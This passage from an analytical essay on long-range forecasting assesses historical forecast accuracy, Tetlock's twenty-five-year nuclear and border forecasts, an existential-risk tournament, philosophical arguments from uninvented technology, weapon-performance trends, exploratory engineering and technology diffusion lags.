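Forecasts about information technology were more accurate in all three collections, so their better record is harder to attribute to the scoring. In Kott and Perconti's collection, statements about sensing, command and cyber warfare scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, although their data did not show why. These results suggest that a single accuracy figure for "technology" averages over fields with quite different records, but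 they do not show that computing will stay predictable.

Kott and Perconti mention another thirty-year check, of 18 statements from 1981 about mental health care. Thirteen (72 per cent) turned out correct. Someone tossing a coin would get thirteen or more right about one time in twenty, so the result is mildly encouraging at best.

### Telephones, flight and free trade

Before the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, prominent Americans made predictions for the next hundred years. Rejeski and Olson, in *Has Futurism Failed?*, give three examples: every well-to-do man would have a telephone at home, people would "navigate in the air", and all countries would be open to trade.

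These are good guesses, but their accuracy is hard to judge. Telephones had existed for seventeen years when the first prediction was made. It came true, but it missed the more important change, which was that by 1993 most American households had a telephone, not only the well-to-do. The Wright brothers flew ten years after the Exposition, but the prediction about air travel would have been just as correct if they had flown in 1992. It could even be counted as already true in 1893, because balloons carried people then. Whether the trade prediction came true depends on how literally one reads it, since the United States had an embargo on Cuba in 1993. Rejeski and Olson chose these three examples because they were close to correct, so they can't be used to estimate how many other predictions failed.

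Isaac Asimov made a fifty-year forecast in 1964, describing life in 2014. Journalists praised it as highly accurate when the year came, but Kott and Perconti, who cite it, know of no quantitative check. The median expert on a RAND panel, also in 1964, gave fusion power even odds of arriving by 1986, and it had not arrived by then.

Some hundred-year forecasts may be impossible to score. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, forecast that the planet would reach its limits within a hundred years if growth trends continued unchanged. If the trends change, as its authors hoped, nobody will be able to tell in 2072 whether the forecast was right.

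Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that most arguments on the subject consist of such anecdotes. He found only a few systematic evaluations (including Albright's, Fye and colleagues' and Kott and Perconti's) and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. He also commissioned the researchers behind one of them to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts, but the outcome was just as disappointing.

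Long-range forecasts are often hard to score because their wording is vague. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" by 1991, which could mean access for thousands of people or for billions. Precise forecasts can be hard to score too. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, and the follow-up team had to guess whether it was right because its sources lacked figures for that year. Near misses are also difficult to classify. A forecast of 6.35 billion people for 2000 was about 4 per cent too high, which is excellent for a twenty-year forecast but counts as a failure if every forecast must be marked true or false.

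Even when their forecasts were clear, forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 per cent confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90. There is usually no baseline either, so a high success rate may only mean that the forecaster chose easy questions. Muehlhauser adds that few organisers planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard, and that the studies were not designed to show which methods helped. He also doubts how closely those exercises resemble the forecasts a grantmaker needs today.

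These objections apply to pessimistic conclusions as much as to optimistic ones. Without a baseline, 14 per cent is as hard to interpret as 76 per cent. Most of the objections concern faults in how people wrote and ran the exercises, so a patient researcher can avoid them by choosing precise questions, asking for probabilities and waiting. Muehlhauser singles out the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, as largely free of these problems, but in 2019 Tetlock's twenty-five-year forecasts had not yet been scored.

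### Bombs and borders after twenty-five years

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2022), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997. In both years, forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidate countries would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues classed four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group as proliferation specialists, and nine of the 1997 group as specialists on borders.

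They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One gave every change a probability of zero. The other gave every country the frequency with which changes actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the Brier scores:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear proliferation** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
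| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

On proliferation, specialists averaged 0.034 across the three horizons and generalists 0.057. On borders the averages were 0.097 and 0.092, so specialists had no advantage, although both groups beat the simple rules. Forecasts on both subjects were still informative at twenty-five years, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that nobody can forecast politics beyond a few years. By then, however, the border forecasts were only slightly better than using the actual frequency, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

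Specialists did better than generalists mainly because they could better distinguish the countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. Both groups were well calibrated, meaning that events they called 20 per cent likely happened about 20 per cent of the time. But specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went nuclear within twenty-five years and 9 per cent to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52 and 13 per cent. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did in 2006.

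Only those three countries changed status. Some of them count more than once in the scores, because forecasters answered questions about them in both years and at several horizons. Tetlock and colleagues report a highly significant difference between specialists and generalists. But their test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, and three events can't provide that much independent evidence.

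The choice of countries also affects how good the forecasters look. Adding Iceland and Fiji would have made everybody look better, so Tetlock and colleagues listed only plausible candidates. Still, the list included Sweden and Brazil, which had given up their programmes, and a newspaper reader could have ranked Pakistan above them without special knowledge. A rule such as "worry about countries with an active weapons programme" would have been a tougher baseline than a single frequency for all. Specialists kept their lead when Tetlock and colleagues looked only at the hard cases, including a version limited to the three actual changes. Their lead therefore didn't come only from easy cases such as Sweden, but this doesn't show that they would have beaten the simple rule.

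Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they set easy questions about a calm period of history. They deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance. But the forecasters worked under poor conditions, spending about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything closer to zero than to 10 per cent down to zero, which they did 65 per cent of the time. More time and a finer scale might have produced better forecasts.

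### Nuclear war by 2047 and 2097

The 1997 group also estimated how likely it was that somebody would use one or more nuclear weapons in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table shows each group's average answer. The last two columns are calculated from those averages and show what each group's 25-year figure would imply if the yearly risk stayed constant.

| Within | Specialists | Others | Constant risk, specialists | Constant risk, others |
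|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | | |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | | |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 21% | 33% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 37% | 55% |

Proliferation specialists estimated less than half as much risk as the others over ten years, but the two groups' estimates were nearly the same over fifty and a hundred years. If both groups had extended their 25-year figures at a constant yearly risk, their estimates would have ended up 18 percentage points apart.

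The other forecasters' answers rise more slowly than a constant yearly risk would imply. This could be reasonable, because disagreement about the yearly risk lowers a group's average forecast for long periods, just as doubt about it lowers a single forecaster's. Or they may be staying too close to their first number, which is how Tetlock and colleagues interpret a similar pattern in the questions about countries.

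The specialists' answers rise faster between 25 and 50 years than a constant risk would imply, and a mixture of high and low constant risks can't explain this. Taken literally, their averages imply a 20 per cent chance of nuclear use between 2022 and 2047 if there was none before, nearly double the chance for the previous quarter century. They imply a chance of about 15 per cent for the fifty years after that. Some specialists may have expected a dangerous middle of the century, but rounding could also produce the jump. Someone who thought the risk was 4 per cent over 25 years and 8 per cent over fifty had to write 0 and then 10.

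The agreement at long range is also weaker than it looks from the averages. Individual answers for a hundred years had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in both groups. With only eleven specialists and 23 others, the averages could easily have matched even if the groups' underlying views differed by ten or more points. The gap between the groups was statistically significant only at ten years, not at 25.

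People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of war at every horizon, and the correlation was stronger at longer horizons. Forecasters' views of deterrence account for about 30 per cent of the variation in the ten-year answers and 59 per cent in the hundred-year ones (calculated by squaring the correlations that Tetlock and colleagues report). The hundred-year forecasts of nuclear war therefore largely reflected what forecasters already believed about deterrence, which may be correct but isn't specific knowledge about 2097.

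Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower probabilities, got better Brier scores than the others at 25 years (0.02 against 0.07). But this result depends on a single outcome. If somebody had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse over the two horizons (0.85 against 0.73). Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk was 5 per cent a year and the world was lucky. At that rate, the chance of going 25 years without one being used is still 28 per cent.

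They had hoped to use forecasters' short-range accuracy to judge which long-range forecasts deserve more trust. The method can't do that on this question, because the forecasters who were more accurate at short range gave almost the same answers for 2047 and 2097 as everyone else.

Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the accuracy scores for the first twenty-five years of forecasts on proliferation and borders, then extended it to fifty and a hundred years. On that curve, proliferation specialists would still be more accurate at a hundred years than someone who gave every outcome a 50 per cent chance. Generalists would be too, though by a smaller margin. A curve of the same form through the specialists' rounded scores at 5 and 25 years gives about 0.07 at fifty years and 0.11 at a hundred. On borders, both groups would do no better than 50 per cent forecasts from shortly after fifty years.

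These are projections, and the 0.25 threshold is easy to meet. Anyone who knows how often a kind of event happens can score 0.25 or better by stating that frequency, so a score below 0.25 doesn't show any knowledge of individual countries. The curve can only rise, although questions about whether something will have happened by a given date can get easier again over very long periods.

### Whether short-range accuracy identifies the people to trust about 2100

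In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger attempt to connect short-range skill with long-range views by running a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, as well as superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about risks by 2100, and earned rewards for persuading one another.

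*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. A difference in accuracy on early questions between the more and less pessimistic participants would have been some reason to prefer one side.

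*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports the results for the first 38 questions. The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

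Both groups made large errors, underestimating progress in AI and overestimating it in climate technology. Superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave them 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

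On average, individual participants did not beat a rule of "no change" or a simple extension of the current trend, even at horizons of three years or less. The median of their answers did better, though there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Tetlock's proliferation specialists did beat simple rules on slow-moving questions, but they had three actual changes to anticipate, and the rules they were compared with were weaker and did not include a trend.

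The near-zero correlations may understate the value of a track record. When an unlikely event doesn't occur, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance and one who gave it 3 per cent get almost the same Brier score, though the second thought it three times as likely. Questions like that can't separate good judges of rare disasters from bad ones. The tournament therefore shows only that the skill measured so far doesn't favour either side, and short-range skill may still matter for forecasts of 2100.

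Karger and colleagues noticed that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when any embarrassing result is far off. The growing influence of deterrence theory on the nuclear forecasts looks similar. But someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also forecast a low risk for the near future and a high one for 2100. The next questions come due in 2030, only about a tenth of the way from the tournament to the end of the century.

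## Do inventions not yet made rule out forecasts of the far future?

Many old forecasts failed because someone later invented something the forecaster had not thought of. Some philosophers and policy writers argue that this is unavoidable, and that long-range forecasting is therefore hopeless whatever its record. Their argument shows that nobody can fully describe a radically new invention before someone thinks of it, but it doesn't rule out forecasting what people will be able to do, what nature will prevent, or how much some quantities will change. Dismissing all forecasts for far dates also requires assuming that people have yet to invent most of the technology that will matter by then. That assumption looks wrong for twenty years ahead, doubtful for fifty and fairly plausible for a hundred.

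### From Popper to the energy supply of 2110

The philosopher Karl Popper set out the general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), his attack on Marx and others who claimed to have found laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through its five steps. Three of them concern forecasting:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
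2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper then concludes that no theory of history can resemble theoretical physics and that the search for laws of history is misguided. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected growing populations to run out of food. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day but couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

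Popper found step 2 convincing in itself, since people can't know today what they will only find out tomorrow, but he admitted that this was no proof. He published a proof separately in 1982, and Naimisha Forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary of it. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

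Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, applied step 2 to inventions in *After Virtue*. He argued that predicting an invention in full requires describing it, which is already inventing it. In an example he credits to Popper, someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub. He then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

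MacIntyre argued only that radically new concepts can't be predicted. Jules Verne's flying machines are not a counterexample, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas and predict a flying machine.

MacIntyre also argued from mathematics. The logician Alonzo Church had proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre concluded that nobody could write a program to pick out some of the formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. Church's theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because it rules out only a procedure that is right about every formula. A program could still give each of ten conjectures a 70 per cent chance of being proved in that time, and seven of them could then be proved.

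The policy version is more concrete. Mills, in *Copenhagen's Future Schlock*, a column on climate policy for Forbes, argues roughly as follows:

1. Plans to limit climate change over a century depend on how much energy people will use in 2110 and where they will get it.
2. The answer depends on the technology of the 22nd century and not on today's.
3. Nobody in 1910 could have forecast the iPhone, and nobody today can forecast its equivalent in 2110.
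4. Governments therefore have no basis for spending money now to bring about a particular energy supply in 2110.

Popper's argument assumes only that new knowledge matters a lot. Mills has to assume it matters so much that today's technology is irrelevant to the outcome. That stronger assumption is a claim about how fast new technologies replace old ones.

Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) shows how a forecast can miss later inventions. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes the economist William Nordhaus on the book, whose hero falls asleep and wakes up in Boston in 2000. Bellamy's Boston is rich, but its machines turn out nineteenth-century products. He did not foresee air travel, nuclear weapons, computers or the internet. He also expected central planning to work very well, a mistake that had little to do with inventions. He came closer to the truth in having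 Bostonians give up money and pay with cardboard credit cards in which shopkeepers punch holes.

### What a forecaster can say without inventing anything

Popper's premises don't fully support his step 3. Knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it. In the passages that Naimisha Forest quotes, Popper himself claimed to have refuted historical prediction only so far as growing knowledge affects the events in question. He also accepted conditional forecasts, such as economists' predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. His argument therefore gives no general reason to reject a question such as how much electricity fusion will supply ten years after the first plant reaches the grid.

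The wheel example does not rule out forecasting what an invention will do. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have said, "One day people will move heavy stones without dragging them." He might have been wrong, but he would not have contradicted himself, because one can describe a task without knowing how anybody will do it. Bellamy correctly forecast that people would buy things without handing over cash, although he wrongly expected them to use cardboard cards.

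Mills's question about 1910 has a good answer in *Die Welt in 100 Jahren* ("The World in 100 Years"), published in Berlin that year. In it, Robert Sloss predicted that everyone would carry a pocket telephone and use it to reach whomever they liked. He knew nothing of transistors or software, and he didn't foresee that people would use the phone mainly for things other than talking. Many other predictions in the book failed, so Sloss's success isn't evidence that such forecasts are usually right. It shows only that the inventions still to come didn't make this one impossible.

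A forecaster can also say something about research without knowing its results. The University of Turku's *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?*, a blog post that discusses MacIntyre's argument, gives the example of fusion. Governments pay for large fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion will ever be commercially useful, but they can estimate the chance that the experiments will settle the question.

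The same post describes another version of the argument, in which the forecaster has the right concepts but lacks evidence. On this version, if a theory implies a discovery that nobody yet believes in, the forecaster has too little reason to trust the theory, and once somebody makes the discovery there is nothing left to predict. But a theory can have plenty of other evidence. Astronomers trusted Newton's theory of gravity for many reasons when they used it in 1846 to work out where an unseen planet should be, and they found Neptune close to that spot.

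Leaving out the details makes a forecast less useful. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) argues that future knowledge will be largely inscrutable to people today, and he describes a trade-off between how informative a forecast is and how safe it is. One can be fairly sure that a tree is between 20 and 30 feet high, and completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. A forecast that people in 2126 will have some way of curing some diseases is as safe and as useless as the second estimate. Forecasting a function avoids MacIntyre's argument, but the function must be fairly specific to give anybody a reason to act.

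Some quantities also change little whatever people invent. Mills himself considers a few things "locked in" for the next 50 or 100 years. There will be more people, with the same desires as now. They will quickly take up technologies that make life more comfortable, and over the centuries they will use more energy. He supports this with the history of fuels. Wood and then coal lost their large shares of the world's energy supply, yet people burn more of each than they did when it dominated.

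This long-range forecast of energy use includes energy from sources that nobody has invented yet. Mills could reasonably reply that total energy use is easier to forecast than the mix of sources, and that a climate planner needs the mix. But that reply gives up the claim that uninvented technology makes the whole subject unpredictable. The remaining question is which quantities can be forecast safely. It is possible to choose wrongly, as Malthus did when he thought food production was one of them.

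### Eight centuries of small arms

A quantity can change and still be predictable. It may keep growing at a regular pace because each invention takes over where the last one reached its limit. Kott and Perconti, who checked the military forecasts of the 1990s, looked for such a quantity in infantry weapons. *Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019) presents data on more than 120 weapons that a single soldier can operate, from medieval bows to assault rifles.

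No single property of these weapons grew steadily, so they combined four: the projectile's speed V, the weapon's effective range D, the projectile's mass M and the rate of fire R. Their measure is proportional to

V^2 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

They set the first exponent at 2 to match the formula for kinetic energy and let a statistical fit choose the others, so that the results would lie as close as possible to a smooth curve. The curve is

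log(measure) = 1 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)²

These are base-10 logarithms, so an increase of 1 means a tenfold improvement. The growth rate rises over time. The table applies both formulas to the eight weapons whose data the paper prints.

| Weapon | Year | Log of the measure | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Crossbow | 1250 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Handgonne (early hand cannon) | 1350 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
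| Harquebus | 1455 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Wheel lock musket | 1595 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Every weapon is within a factor of four of the curve, while the measure grows almost forty-thousandfold from the longbow to the M27. Gunpowder weapons started out behind, with the handgonne about a sixth as good as the longbow by this measure. Nobody in the twelfth century could have described an assault rifle, but the same curve fits both it and the longbow.

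Nobody in the twelfth century had the curve either, so Kott and colleagues fitted the exponents only to weapons that existed by 1800 and compared the resulting forecasts with what came later, up to 1900 and up to 2015. They repeated the test from 1900. The average error was 11 per cent. This must be an error in the logarithm, because individual weapons miss the curve by factors of two or three. For a weapon near 6 on that scale, it means being wrong by a factor of four or five. The curve rises more than three-hundredfold between 1800 and 2015, so a forecast with an error of that size would still have been informative, even though a forecaster in 1800 knew nothing of metal cartridges or automatic fire.

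However, Kott and colleagues chose the four properties and the candidate curves with knowledge from 2019 that their forecaster of 1800 would have lacked. A real forecaster in the eighteenth century might well have picked muzzle energy, the energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon. It had grown from about 110 joules for the longbow to 3,350 for the Brown Bess, but it is only about 1,700 for the M27. Designers had moved to small, fast bullets that a soldier can carry and fire in large numbers, so anybody extending the old trend would have wrongly predicted an increase.

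The measure also depends on which growth curve one assumes, and Kott and colleagues tried five. With simple exponential growth, the exponent for the rate of fire is 0.02, which would mean that soldiers gained almost nothing from firing faster. With another curve, it is 0.92. They rejected the exponential partly because 0.02 was implausible, and they left open whether their measure represents performance at all. A forecast of the measure's value in 2050 is therefore much harder to use than a forecast of range.

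Their forecast for 2050 is a logarithm of 6.97. The best weapon in their data had reached 6.18, so the forecast implies roughly a sixfold improvement. But the curve passed 6.18 in about 1991, so the best weapon of the 2010s was some twenty-five years behind it. Nearly half of the expected improvement would only bring weapons back up to the curve. The gap may be an accident, or it may be the first sign that the trend is levelling off.

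To see whether the forecast was feasible, they added up the potential gains from research already under way. Bullets 10 per cent faster and 80 per cent heavier, together with a 70 per cent longer range from computerised aiming, would raise the logarithm by 0.78, close to the required 0.80. The match depends partly on choosing 70 per cent from a stated range of 50 to 100, since the ends of that range would give totals of 0.65 and 0.95. The check is still sensible because it identifies what would have to succeed for the trend to continue.

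A regular trend in one technology doesn't show that most technologies have one. People publish the trends they find, and nobody knows how many researchers looked at other technologies and found nothing. Farmer and Lafond's cost records had a similar bias because they included only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. Even a perfect forecast of infantry weapons made in 1800 would have covered rifles, which came to decide less and less in war, but not tanks, bombers or nuclear weapons.

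### Reasoning from physical law

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a method called exploratory engineering that uses no trends. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes a passage in which he contrasts it with forecasting what people will do and describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who showed in the early 1900s that rockets could reach space.

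Tsiolkovsky's equation makes clear how such reasoning works. If a rocket has mass m₀ at the start and m₁ when its propellant is gone, and the exhaust leaves the engine at speed v, the rocket's speed changes by

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

Getting into orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, the rocket must start out 23 times as heavy as it ends up. About 96 per cent of its starting mass would have to be propellant, leaving 4 per cent for tanks, engines and cargo. If the rocket drops an empty stage halfway, each stage supplies only half the Δv, and the propellant's share falls to 79 per cent of the mass at each ignition, which makes the rocket hard but plausible to build.

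Before anyone could build a multistage chemical rocket capable of reaching orbit, those who studied the matter were confident that it could be done. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) explains that the engineering and metalworking needed for large aerospace vehicles were missing, but engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably well.

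Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903, but nobody could have used it to predict that the first satellite would go up in 1957 rather than 1930 or 2050. The timing depended partly on the nuclear warhead, which nobody had conceived in 1903. The rocket that carried the satellite was a missile that the Soviet government had paid for in order to deliver such warheads. *Timing Technology*, an essay on why good ideas so often come too early, argues more generally that people can foresee progress long in advance, but bottlenecks make its exact timing too hard to get right.

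Exploratory engineering can therefore establish whether the probability on an arrival curve can ever rise above zero, but not when it rises. Its firmest forecasts are negative. If physical law forbids a device, the curve stays at zero in both 2076 and 2126.

Even these forecasts need careful wording, because a limit on one design may not apply to another. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated that a solar cell with one light-absorbing junction can turn at most about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity. That limit still stands for single-junction cells, but engineers have exceeded a third by stacking several junctions that absorb different colours. It is therefore safe to forecast that no single-junction cell will exceed the limit in 2126, but the same forecast for all solar cells is already false.

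Mills's deeper worry is that the principles of physics may themselves change within a century, as they did after 1910 with relativity and quantum theory. New physics can add possibilities, as it did with nuclear energy, but it rarely invalidates what engineers had already established. Relativity did not change the rocket calculation, because rockets move far too slowly for the correction to matter. New physics is therefore less likely to overturn a claim that something is possible than a claim that something is impossible, provided that the reasoning stays within tested conditions.

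Even if a forecast is right that a device is possible, the device may never exist. Mills mentions the flying cars and the colonies on the moon and under the sea that people once expected, none of which physics forbids. Airliners are an even clearer case, because Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, and all airliners since then have flown slower than sound.

Edge's *Drexler's Law* gives Drexler's principle as "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." If that were reliable, proving a technology possible would be enough to forecast that it will eventually arrive. But the principle is a generalisation about what people choose to build and pay for, not a law of physics, and aircraft speeds don't fit it well.

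Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that build things atom by atom. In 2013, according to Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), he was still lecturing on what physics implied about their potential. The chemist Richard Smalley had meanwhile argued that chemistry rules out such machines, so even their possibility was disputed. The school's summary of the lecture describes reasoning from physics as a way to answer "a limited yet illuminating range of questions". Those answers can help someone decide whether to fund research into a technology, but they are much less useful to someone who needs to know whether it will be in use by 2076.

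### How much of it is still uninvented?

Whether today's technology is irrelevant to 2110 depends on how long inventions take to spread. If they normally take decades, most of what people will use in twenty years must already exist somewhere.

Comin and Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. The average includes poor countries, so rich ones usually waited less. It measures the delay before a country adopts a technology, but most of its people may wait much longer. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), by Gross, Hanna and colleagues, examines historical cases that took from 20 to almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use.

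If the forecast horizon is H years and an invention takes L years to spread, an invention not yet made can be in wide use at the end only if it is made within the next H − L years. The table sets L to each end of the range for energy and to Comin and Hobijn's average.

| Horizon | L = 20 years | L = 45 years | L = 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 years | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 years | 80 | 55 | 30 |

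The numbers in the table can also be read as percentages if we assume that people invent important technologies at a steady rate and that each one stays important for a century after it has spread. Each number is then the share of the technologies important at the horizon that nobody has invented so far. That share is between zero and 30 per cent at fifty years and between 30 and 80 per cent at a hundred. If technologies stayed important for only fifty years, the percentages would double, up to a maximum of 100, and the fifty-year share could reach 60 per cent.

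These figures are rough. They would be higher if the rate of invention were increasing or the lags were shorter, and both studies cover technologies that succeeded, many of them old. The lags also depend on what one counts as the invention. For solar power, that could be the discovery in 1839 that light can produce a current, or the first practical silicon cell in 1954, a difference of 115 years. The calculation also gives every technology equal weight, although a single one can matter more than all the others together.

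Mills's examples fit the table quite well. He lists inventions from around 1960, including the integrated circuit, the laser, the light-emitting diode, the communications satellite and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The technology that surprised people in 2010 was built on these inventions, so much of what mattered to a fifty-year forecast made in the 1960s already existed or was about to. Mills asks, "Who forecast their impacts?", and he is right that few people did. But those who didn't failed to see what would follow from known inventions, and neither Popper's argument nor MacIntyre's shows that such a failure is inevitable.

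He also mentions experts who forecast, about four decades before he wrote, that the internal combustion engine would be gone by 2000. By his count, almost a billion more of these engines were on the road when he wrote than when the experts made their forecast. The experts wrongly assumed that new technology would make the old irrelevant, and Mills makes the same assumption about energy in 2110.

The premise holds up better over a hundred years. Mills's list for 1910 includes the washing machine, the air conditioner and the aeroplane, all of which still mattered in 2010, but computers, nuclear power and the internet did not exist in 1910. Nearly everything that Nordhaus faults Bellamy for failing to foresee had not been invented by 1888.

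The International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050* (2021) appears to measure directly how much one scenario for 2050 depends on unfinished technologies. In the scenario, the world's energy system stops adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere by 2050, and almost half of that year's emission cuts come from technologies that were at the prototype or demonstration stage in 2021. In the agency's 2023 update, the share from technologies not yet on the market had fallen to about 35 per cent.

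The technologies counted in the higher figure exist as prototypes, although people sometimes cite the figure as proof that the energy system of 2050 depends on things that don't exist. The agency could include these technologies in its scenario only because it could name them and estimate their costs. A modeller has no way to enter an invention nobody has conceived, so the share that depends on such inventions is zero in any scenario of this kind. The count therefore measures how much of the plan depends on finishing known technologies in time. The scenario also describes one way to reach a target, so a forecaster who doubts that the world will reach the target can't read it as a prediction.

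### From fission to the bomb in under seven years

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. The United States tested a nuclear bomb in July 1945 and used two more to destroy Japanese cities the following month. A seven-year forecast of warfare made in the autumn of 1938 would have missed nuclear weapons if it had relied on the usual lags between discovery and use.

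The same discovery took much longer to change the electricity supply. Britain opened the Calder Hall nuclear power station in 1956, but reactors did not supply about a sixth of the world's electricity until around 1990, half a century after the discovery. That is an ordinary lag for an energy technology, which has to compete on price and needs hundreds of plants to change a global total. The bomb came sooner because a government at war paid for it almost regardless of cost, and because a handful of bombs were enough to have a large effect. For forecasts up to twenty years ahead, the dangerous surprises are therefore inventions that can have a large effect in small numbers and have one rich, determined buyer.

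Fission also shows that a forecast can describe roughly what an invention will do without explaining correctly how it will work. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, twenty-four years before the discovery of uranium fission. He had the function roughly right but the mechanism wrong, since his bombs went on exploding for days. MacIntyre would call this foretelling rather than rational prediction, and he would have a point, because people at the time had no good way to tell that Wells was right. Robert Millikan, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, later wrote that any appreciable amount of atomic energy to tap was highly improbable.

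A careful forecaster in 1930 could have listened to both and given nuclear weapons by 1950 a probability of a few per cent. That forecast would have been defensible and, with hindsight, more useful than leaving the weapons out or waiting until somebody understood the mechanism.

### The milestones that nobody can list

Uninvented technology is a problem for forecasts about capabilities as well as forecasts about dates, though people who want to replace dates with capabilities sometimes use it as their main argument. Forecasting when a capability will arrive, which capability will come first, or what will follow from it requires a named milestone. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* summarises Rescher's view that people's questions can't reach beyond their concepts. The ancient Romans had never thought of an electronic computer, so they couldn't have predicted its effects or put it on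 a list of milestones.

Careful wording solves part of the problem. In 1888, a forecaster could have fixed the year and asked, "How long will the journey from Boston to London take in 2000?" Or she could have fixed the capability and asked, "When will somebody first cross the Atlantic in less than a day?", which John Alcock and Arthur Brown did by aeroplane in 1919. She could have asked either question without having thought of an aeroplane. If she had asked about the first steamship to cross in a day, their flight would not have counted.

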